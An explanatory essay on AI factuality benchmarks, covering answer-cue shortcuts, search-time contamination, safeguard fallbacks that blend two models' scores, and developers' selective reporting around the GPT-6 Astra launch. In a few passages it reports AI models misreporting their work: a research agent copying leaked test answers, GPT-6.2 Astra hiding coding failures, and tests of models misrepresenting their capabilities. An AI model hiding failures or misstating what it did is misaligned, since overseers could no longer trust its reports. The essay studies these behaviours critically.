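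*New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format where possible. It argues that models had probably made little use of the shortcut, because nearly all the models tested scored higher with two options than with the longer list. If the paraphrases had been giving the answer away, capable models should have done better on the longer list. This is weak evidence, because a model that guesses at random gets 50% right with two options and only 20% with five.

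The answer options in the new version also contain clues to which one is true. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options alone, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time without seeing the question.

Much simpler cues can also help distinguish true answers from false ones. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, and the length and variety of its words. About 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A basic statistical classifier using only these six features told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy.

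HaluEval QA and MedHallu, two hallucination tests, have the same weakness to a greater degree. Given a random true answer and a random false one, the six-feature classifier would rank the true one higher about 97% of the time on HaluEval QA and 82% on MedHallu, compared with about 72% on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval QA, most of the signal comes from answer length.

These results show that a model could score well without knowing the facts, but not that chatbots do so. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that sees both the question and the options may not use the shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest cues, which left 476 of 790 and cut their classifier's accuracy to 52%. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the cues probably didn't determine which models ranked higher.

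Training on the test's answers is riskier. When Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B on the original pairs, it got 27% right on new pairs in which the false answers had the cues that make an answer look true. Training on the cleaned pairs raised this to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Before publishing a multiple-choice test, its developers can easily check whether the options give away the answers by training a simple classifier on the options without the questions and seeing whether it beats chance. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience don't have this problem because the model has to write its own answer.

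### Search, reasoning effort and prompts

A tester can change a score by many points without changing the model. The differences in this table all come from a single model under two sets of conditions.

| Change | Model and measure | Before | After | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search turned on | DeepSeek-R1-0528, SimpleQA accuracy | 28% | 92% | DeepSeek |
| Effort raised from high to max | Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience net score | 64 | 67 | Artificial Analysis |
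| Effort raised from medium to high | Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | Artificial Analysis |
| Prompt asks for a best guess | GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA wrong share of all questions | 21% | 77% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Prompt announces a one-point penalty | Grok 4, SimpleQA net score | 2 | 22 | Kalai and colleagues |

Search makes the largest difference to accuracy, and anyone who uses the model with search on gets this gain. But the score is misleading if someone compares it with the score of a model that answered from memory, or expects the same accuracy from software that doesn't use search.

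A model with search may also find a copy of the test online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave SimpleQA to three of Perplexity's search products and checked the pages the products retrieved for copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Sonar Pro retrieved a copy on 52 of the 4,326 questions, or 1.2%, and the other two products did slightly less often. The researchers also tried search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which almost never returned a Hugging Face page.

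Sonar Pro got all 52 of those questions right. Its accuracy on the rest was about 7 points lower, though with so few questions the difference could be chance. Across the three tests in the experiment, blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by roughly 15%. Even a 15-point drop on 1.2% of SimpleQA's questions would lower the overall score by only about 0.2 points, so leaked copies on Hugging Face explain almost none of the gain from search.

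Other sites may also have copies of the test. SimpleQA scores were lower when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the test's release. Later copies of the test could explain the difference, but the filter may also have removed useful pages unrelated to the test.

Leakage is much worse for older tests that students use to revise. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, Alibaba's open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from medical exams, the agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer in nearly a quarter of cases, compared with about 1% on the newer MedXpertQA. When the agent found a leaked answer, it usually dropped its earlier reasoning and copied the answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks of all kinds raised scores by up to 4%,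 with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Testers can detect such leaks by saving every search query and page. Wang and colleagues compared the text of each page with the question and had a language model judge whether the page revealed the answer. On one test with full human checks, this method found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

Reasoning effort usually affects scores less than search does, but a developer can choose which effort setting to report after seeing the results. OpenAI notes under its launch table for GPT-6 Astra that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the maximum favors lucky results, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but this effect is small on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found a standard deviation of at most half a point in the net score. If five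 settings were equally good, the best of five results would on average be only about 0.6 points too high. The 3-point difference between Claude Fable 5.2's high and max settings is therefore probably real, but a customer who pays for the high setting won't get those extra points.

A bigger problem arises if a developer picks the best setting separately for each measure. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the developer could report accuracy at high effort and the hallucination rate at medium effort, but no user would get both results from the same setting.

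Developers also sometimes add instructions for a particular test. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra in a message to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI disclosed the message and wrote that it had not optimised it for the test, but the launch table has no score without it. On factual questions, a single sentence about guessing or penalties can affect the score more than a new model generation does, as the last two rows of the table show.

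Readers can allow for all these effects if the tester publishes the prompt, the tools and the effort setting with each score. The best check is to run both models under the same conditions, which Artificial Analysis lists among its testing principles.

### Which model answered the question

The model named in a results table may not have written all the answers credited to it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Outside software that called the model directly got a refusal, and testers could send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the question as failed.

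Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis included those answers, so the published score is a blend of two models. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores with and without Opus 4.8's help. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second with that help, but scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Its overall score on Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so an average can hide a large effect in one subject.

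Refusals can look like an improvement in hallucination scores. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 8. Its safeguards then block 10 of those questions. Without the block, it would have got 8 of the 10 right and 1 wrong, and abstained on 1. An older model would get 6 of the 10 right and 3 wrong, and abstain on 1.

| Treatment of the ten blocked questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of non-correct responses | Net score |
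|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 |
| Refusals count as abstentions | 72 | 11 | 17 | 39% | 61 |
| The older model answers | 78 | 14 | 8 | 64% | 64 |

Counting refusals as abstentions lowers the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, by about a third, even though the model gives eight fewer correct answers and only one fewer wrong answer. Artificial Analysis says blocked questions may lower a model's scores but considers the effect immaterial. Blocked questions could also make the model look better by lowering its hallucination rate.

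The practice has spread to comparisons by competitors. In the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations. OpenAI had used Claude Opus 5 to answer the prompts that Fable 5.1 refused, and disclosed this in a footnote. Opus 5 alone scored 56.4%.

A blended score is right for a customer who will use the model with its safeguards on, but not for judging what the model knows. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, separates the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those where Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8% on the first group and 17.6% on the second. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the difference between the models. The fairest comparison would run a rival model on only the tasks that Fable 5 did alone.

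### From short questions to long answers

Training on short factual questions can raise a SimpleQA score by teaching a model facts or by teaching it when to abstain. Neither gain necessarily carries over to long answers. A model that has learned to abstain can reply "I don't know" when asked for someone's birthday, but in a biography it has to leave out the doubtful date and still write the rest. It may also give the correct date when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer text, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found.

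The evidence on whether such training carries over to long answers is indirect. In OpenAI's August 2025 figures, GPT-5-thinking's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA was only 6 percentage points below o3's, yet it made less than a fifth as many factual errors in long answers, even without web search. A developer can evidently improve long answers greatly in ways that barely affect SimpleQA. Because the two models differ in many ways, these figures can't show whether training on short questions alone would make long answers more accurate.

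An experiment could show whether practising on short factual questions also makes a model's long answers more accurate. A developer would train two copies of one model, identical except that only one practised on such questions, and have both write long answers about subjects outside the practice set. Graders would count the false claims and the total claims in each answer, so that a model couldn't appear more accurate just by writing less. Google's 2023 comparison of Gemini Pro with and without factuality training had a similar design, but the published results don't separate short answers from long ones.

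## Whether developers report selectively

A developer reports selectively if it chooses which results to publish based on how good they make its model look. A missing score proves little by itself, because companies also drop tests for good reasons. Never reporting a certain test is unhelpful, but it isn't selective in the way that reporting the test only after good results would be.

### Four forms and their innocent causes

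| Form | Possible innocent cause | Evidence of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a test | The best models all score near the maximum, or the answers have leaked | The test still separated models, and outside scores for the developer's models had fallen |
| Replacing a test | The new test fixes faults or is closer to real use | The new model does worse on the old test, and the developer doesn't show both results |
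| Choosing favourable comparisons | The baseline is simply the previous model | The models ran under different conditions, or the baseline changes whenever another one gives a bigger gain |
| Giving too little detail to check | Private questions can't leak into training data | The developer withholds facts that give nothing away, such as the number of questions |

Saturation is the easiest of these explanations to check. DeepSeek's models reached 97% on SimpleQA with web search, so a developer could fairly call that version of the test saturated. Without search, GPT-5-thinking answered only 55% of questions correctly in August 2025, which left much room for improvement.

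A developer that changes tests can remove most of the suspicion of selective reporting by running both the old and new tests once on the same models. Artificial Analysis did this when it published net scores from both versions of AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's GPT-5 card also included both old and new tests, reporting SimpleQA results in the same section as results from the new test on ChatGPT prompts.

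Scores for older models can also change without selective reporting, because OpenAI retests recent versions of them. In a preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots results across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving one score, which makes it harder to pick a flattering setting.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then took it down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to trace the figures. OpenAI first blamed a fault in its publishing system, then an internet outage. It later told Forlini that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

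In the first archived copy, from 2:23 p.m., the row "Internal hallucination benchmark" showed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was unchanged at 3:11 p.m. OpenAI began linking to the post on X at 3:32 p.m., but many people who followed the link got an error message. The page was loading properly by 5:20 p.m., when an archived copy showed 2% and 9.4%. By the evening of 4 September the figures were back to 4.2% and 12.2%, and they are the same in later copies.

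Other figures changed as well. The last column shows how the first change affected Astra's lead.

| Test and model | First version | Changed to | Later copies | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | See below |
| Internal hallucination benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | See below |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% | Larger |
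| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Larger |
| ExploitBench on recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Smaller |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Smaller |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Smaller |

The change to the hallucination row made Astra look better relative to Sol, whose rate went from 2.9 to 4.7 times Astra's, but Astra's lead in percentage points shrank slightly, from 8.0 to 7.4. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts. If OpenAI had only rerun Astra until it got a lucky score, Sol's rate would not have changed. A change to something the two runs shared, such as the grader or the question set, seems more likely. That doesn't explain why OpenAI restored the old figures a day later.

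OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were "our best estimate of available model performance". It didn't say which of these causes had halved Astra's hallucination rate.

Whether chance alone could explain a change from 4.2% to 2% depends on the number of questions. If OpenAI ran a 200-question test twice and the true rate was about 3%, the difference between the two runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a change of this size would be unremarkable. With 2,000 questions, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 points, and chance would almost never produce such a change. Two runs on identical questions would usually differ even less than this calculation assumes.

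Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini about this gap, saying that OpenAI's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. OpenAI could have published that number without revealing anything about the questions. Reuel and Hardy also said that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that doing so helps their marketing.

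Nearly all the percentages in the FrontierMath row, old and new, fit a test of 41 problems, so each answer would change a score by about 2.4 points. On that assumption, Fable 5.1's reported score went from 36 correct answers to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. The older Claude Fable 5 also has 87.8% in an English version of OpenAI's post and 90.2% in a Japanese one. These discrepancies look more like careless handling of a large table than a plan, although the early errors on this test favoured Astra.

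OpenAI explained one of its reversals in a footnote, but included no footnote for the hallucination row. The company attributes Sol's 5.5% on recent software flaws to the test's limit of 300 turns, and says the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch because the model, its settings and the grading are still changing. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a figure. OpenAI already does something like this in the system card, which opens with a dated change log, but Forlini had to use an internet archive to find the changes to the launch post.

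### What the 4.2% probably measures

OpenAI doesn't define the internal hallucination benchmark in the launch post. It does describe a "capability-hallucination evaluation", on which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also writes that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its "capabilities and affordances" (what it can do and which tools it has). For example, a model would fail such a test if it promised to email a file when it couldn't send email.

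The restored figures fit that description because their ratio is 2.9 (12.2 divided by 4.2). The temporary figures don't, because their ratio is 4.7. OpenAI also put the row under "Alignment", next to tests of whether Astra evades restrictions. OpenAI's system card includes two other tests of misleading statements, which fit less well. Sol's failure rate was four times Astra's in the test for false reports about coding work, and ten times Astra's in the test for admitting that a search tool was unavailable.

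The row therefore probably concerns what Astra says about itself, not what it says about the world. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and a factual test could also happen to show a threefold gain. If the inference is right, 4.2% is not the share of Astra's factual statements that are false. In the card's hallucination section, OpenAI uses only conversations that users had flagged, and again doesn't say how many.

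### Comparisons in the launch table

The hallucination row has no scores for the four models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI could test at least some rival models on its own benchmarks. In the same part of the table, it listed error rates on its internal test of safe computer use of 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, against 2.4% for Astra. Most of the other alignment rows also have blanks for rivals, so the reason could be cost or the difficulty of adapting the tests. Without rivals' hallucination scores, readers can't tell whether 4.2% is good for a leading model.

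A clearer case of an unlike comparison involves ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test rather than a factuality test. The launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that Astra's score came from OpenAI's harness, while Sol's came from the standard harness used by ARC Prize, which runs the test. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

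Under matching conditions, Astra still led Sol, by 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness for Astra, but not that Sol's score came from a different one. The choice of harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

The launch table has no separate row for AA-Omniscience, although Astra improved on Sol in that benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on launch day that, at maximum effort, wrong answers fell from 92% of non-correct responses for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra therefore gave roughly half as many wrong answers. For example, if Sol answered half the questions correctly, it answered 46% wrongly and Astra about 23%, and the ratio would be similar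 at other accuracies.

OpenAI thus left out a public test on which it could have claimed a large improvement in factual accuracy. Its previous models had done poorly on the test. Aigazine reported a rate of about 89% for GPT-5.4, close to Sol's 92%. A company that published only good scores would have added the test when it released Astra. Astra's 51% was still a high rate, but the launch table includes other results on which Astra trailed. Fable 5.1 beat it by 65.7 to 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index and by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

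### Which factuality measures disappeared

This table lists the main factuality tests that developers reported at selected releases. The last column shows tests that appear in the developer's previous row but not in the current one.

| Release | Tests reported | Tests no longer reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | TruthfulQA, internal questions | – |
| GPT-4.5 and o3, early 2025 | PersonQA, SimpleQA | TruthfulQA, internal questions |
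| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA, ChatGPT prompts, LongFact and FActScore prompts | PersonQA |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | ChatGPT prompts | SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore prompts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged conversations | ChatGPT prompts |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Flagged and fact-heavy conversations, high-stakes questions | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations | Fact-heavy conversations, high-stakes questions |
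| Claude 3, March 2024 | 100Q-Hard, Easy-Medium QA, Multi-factual | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AA-Omniscience | 100Q-Hard, Easy-Medium QA, Multi-factual |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | FACTS Grounding, SimpleQA | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | FACTS Benchmark Suite, SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Grounding as a separate score, SimpleQA |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | None in the model card's table | FACTS Benchmark Suite, SimpleQA Verified |
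| Grok 3, February 2025 | SimpleQA | – |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Error rates on user requests and biographies | SimpleQA |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | SimpleQA without search | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | SimpleQA with search | SimpleQA without search |

No developer in the table kept the same set of tests from one row to the next. These changes make selective reporting easy but don't prove it, and several have ordinary explanations. TruthfulQA had been public for years and no longer separated the best models. On the FActScore prompts, GPT-5-thinking-mini's error rate with browsing was already about 1%, too low for the grader to measure reliably. The new GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates about 60% lower on OpenAI's fact-heavy and high-stakes sets, so the company had no bad trend to hide when it left those sets out a month later.

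Outside scores also indicate that xAI did not switch measures to hide a falling score. Kalai and colleagues measured 49% accuracy for Grok 4 on SimpleQA, above the 43.6% that xAI had published for Grok 3, so xAI's score on the old measure was rising, at least until Grok 4.1. DeepSeek's score without search had fallen slightly, but DeepSeek published that decline before it switched.

Google's change with Gemini 3 Pro is the case that best fits selective reporting. Earlier launch tables reported a separate FACTS Grounding score, but for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported only the average for the new FACTS suite. Cheng and colleagues found that the new model scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Grounding part, a decline the average did not show. Consistent with this, Vectara's test found unsupported content in 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries. But Cheng and colleagues work on the suite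 for Google, which published their breakdown a month after the launch. Google also had a good reason to prefer a broader test, and it may have chosen the average without regard to the Grounding result.

OpenAI's use of SimpleQA is harder to judge. OpenAI reported it in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, but not in the GPT-5.2 card that December. Between the two, Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro listed GPT-5.1 at 34.9% on SimpleQA Verified. That is 20 points below GPT-5-thinking's score on the original test, while the scores of models that Haas and colleagues tested on both versions differed by less than five points. Taken alone, this looks as if OpenAI dropped the test after its score fell sharply.

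GPT-5.1 had a net score above zero on AA-Omniscience, while GPT-5 at high effort scored −10, so GPT-5.1's low accuracy in Google's table may partly reflect more abstention. Google may also have used a different reasoning setting. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing SimpleQA results for both models, with abstentions, from the same run.

Outsiders can't do this kind of check on private tests. OpenAI stopped reporting PersonQA right after o3 and o4-mini did worse on it than o1. The timing is the most suspicious in OpenAI's record, but only OpenAI can run the questions on GPT-5. Outsiders can't run Anthropic's 100Q-Hard either, although its 100 questions were written to target Claude 2's weaknesses and would have needed replacing anyway.

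Google's later omission of factuality scores looks less like concealment. Gemini 4 Argon had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis, rather than Google, publicised the improvement. If Google had removed factuality from its tables only to avoid bad news, it would have had good reason to bring it back.

### Audits of what developers publish

The best-known audit of reporting across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering subjects such as training data, evaluations and how people use the model. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The team had changed the indicators and the list of companies, which explains part of the fall. The index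 measures how much a company discloses, so a low score can't show that the company hid bad results in particular.

To judge a model's score, readers need to know how much of the test was in its training data. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024) found that only nine of 30 developers published this information or released data that would let others work it out. Readers could not rule out contamination for the other 21. This is the mildest version of the fourth form of selective reporting, since most of the 21 withheld the information whether their scores were good or bad.

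*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared how 186 developer reports published at release and 183 post-release evaluations covered harms such as bias and environmental damage. It found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that outside evaluators covered several of these subjects in more depth. This suggests that companies may stop measuring what they don't compete on, but factuality differs in that customers ask about it and launch posts often advertise it.

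The most direct evidence that developers choose which scores to report after seeing them comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

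Testing many versions raises the winning score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with some random error, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above its true level. In practice the versions differ, so some of the winner's advantage is real. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said they had publicly announced their policy on private testing.

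The model Meta tested also differed from the one it released. Forlini recalls that Meta denied using an internal version to artificially raise Llama 4's results, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not which are true, so this doesn't show that Meta or anyone else inflated a factuality score. The Arena kept records of the private versions, but when a developer runs SimpleQA on its own computers, outsiders have no record of the discarded runs.

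### Bad results that developers published themselves

Several companies have reported hallucination results that made their own models look worse. The best example is from April 2025, when OpenAI reported a higher hallucination rate for o3 on PersonQA, its private test. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the increase, and OpenAI could have left PersonQA out of o3's system card without anyone noticing. Publishing the figures led to headlines like Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*.

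Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5, and xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more dishonest under pressure than Grok 4. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the smaller GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the health test HealthBench, after adjusting for length. OpenAI's tests also found the main fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was twice as likely to hide coding failures, according to *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026).

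Mistakes can also lower a developer's own scores. After OpenAI corrected its misconfigured health tests, Astra scored 64.7% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 63.4% in the launch post. If the launch figure came from the same faulty set-up, OpenAI had understated the model's performance.

In August 2026 OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use. These settings will often produce worse scores for factual accuracy, so the choice is also some evidence against selective reporting.

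Where a company puts a bad result affects who sees it. In its launch post for o3, OpenAI reported that outside experts had found 20% fewer major errors than with o1 on difficult real-world tasks. It put the unfavorable PersonQA figures in the system card, which far fewer people read. Both results can be true, since the experts judged different tasks from those in PersonQA, but a customer who read only the post would have expected o3 to be more reliable overall.

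The timing of disclosure also matters. OpenAI published GPT-5.1's error rates, which were worse than GPT-5's, in the card for GPT-5.2, a month after GPT-5.1 came out. By then, publishing them benefited OpenAI, because GPT-5.2 looked better against GPT-5.1 than against GPT-5. AINews reported that OpenAI used the GPT-5.1 comparison in its announcement. Comparing a new model with the one it replaces is normal, and the card included all three models.

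## Whether answers have become more accurate, and whether published scores caused it

More than half of GPT-5's answers on AA-Omniscience were wrong in November 2025, compared with about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers to the same questions in September 2026. Google's and Anthropic's models also improved, so answers from memory have become more accurate, at least on difficult professional questions. There is less evidence about everyday use, and some of it suggests the opposite. It is much less certain that publishing the scores caused the improvement, partly because most of OpenAI's models kept guessing often for months after the test appeared.

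### The same questions over ten months

Artificial Analysis kept the original 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, which models answer without web search, until October 2026, long enough to compare several generations of models. The table shows Artificial Analysis's published accuracy and net scores, and the other columns are calculated from them. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers, and the wrong share of answers given excludes both.

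| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | About 62% | About 19% | About 19% | About 24% | About 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 42% | 16 |
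| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% | 33 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% | 43 |

The Astra row is an estimate based on an assumed net score of 43 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% at that setting and listed net scores of 43 and 44 at the next two settings down.

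Anthropic's models improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis, the net score rose by 38 points between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5, with 29 points from more right answers and 9 from fewer wrong ones. Fable 5 also abstained much less, though its score includes an older model's answers to questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. The share of given answers that were wrong fell by almost half. Yet the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 63% for Fable 5 and about 73% for Fable 5.1.

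Google's models improved in two steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was just as likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. At launch, its accuracy was 53%, compared with 39% for the previous leaders, and its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about as many correct answers as Gemini 3 Pro and only a little over half as many wrong ones.

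That second step came from abstaining, but abstaining at random would not have produced it alone. In every 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 19 more than Gemini 3 Pro, giving 1 fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong ones. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined another 19 at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and its net score would have fallen from 16 to 13. There are two possible explanations, both good for users: Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at recognising which of its answers were likely to be wrong, or it had learned enough new facts to replace the right answers it withheld.

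OpenAI's models took the same two steps in the same order, but more slowly. GPT-5.5 got 18 more questions right per 100 than GPT-5 and 12 fewer wrong, and it abstained even less. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers but also gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often. Its net score of 20 was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33 and Claude Opus 4.7's 26. The big drop in wrong answers, by about half, came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two months apart, while accuracy rose only slightly.

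Scores for later models come from the new version of the test (1.1), which has harder questions, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. They still give a rough lower limit on the improvement. Gemini 4 Argon had a net score of 46 on the new version, 13 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old one. About 4% of the answers Argon gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the new version, 24 points above Fable 5.1's score on the old one. GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, where the third-place score is 64.

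Small differences in the table mean little, because Artificial Analysis changed the grader twice while the questions stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% at launch to 56% on a later version of the leaderboard, with no announced change to the model. That version also listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, compared with 48% at launch, which is almost certainly a listing error. A three-point shift in grading is too small to explain the main changes in the table.

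### Cited claims in longer conversations

People seldom use a chatbot to answer one obscure question at a time. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where they had to cite sources for their factual claims. The conversations began with 950 questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic mentioned a plan to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must say whether this testimony is admissible.

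After each reply, a second language model played the user and asked a follow-up question, for three turns in all. An automatic judge then checked the replies:

1. It extracted claims that came with a citation, and the researchers sampled up to five from each reply.
2. It searched for the cited source and opened the full text, including PDFs, because the snippets in search results often leave out the relevant passage.
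3. It decided whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination.

For programming questions, the judge read the whole reply and flagged it if any package, import or function in it did not exist. For example, the judge would flag a reply with an instruction to install "pandas-pro", a made-up package.

A true statement with an unsuitable citation counts as a hallucination under these rules. The rates therefore measure whether the cited sources support the claims, and they are much higher than the share of claims that are false. The average in the last column also combines per-claim rates for three subjects with a per-reply rate for the fourth.

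| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in all four subjects, by 11 points on average. Some of that gain could be chance. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 29% at low reasoning effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high, an uneven pattern that suggests chance can move the rate by several points. But chance is unlikely to explain a gain of about ten points in each of four subjects.

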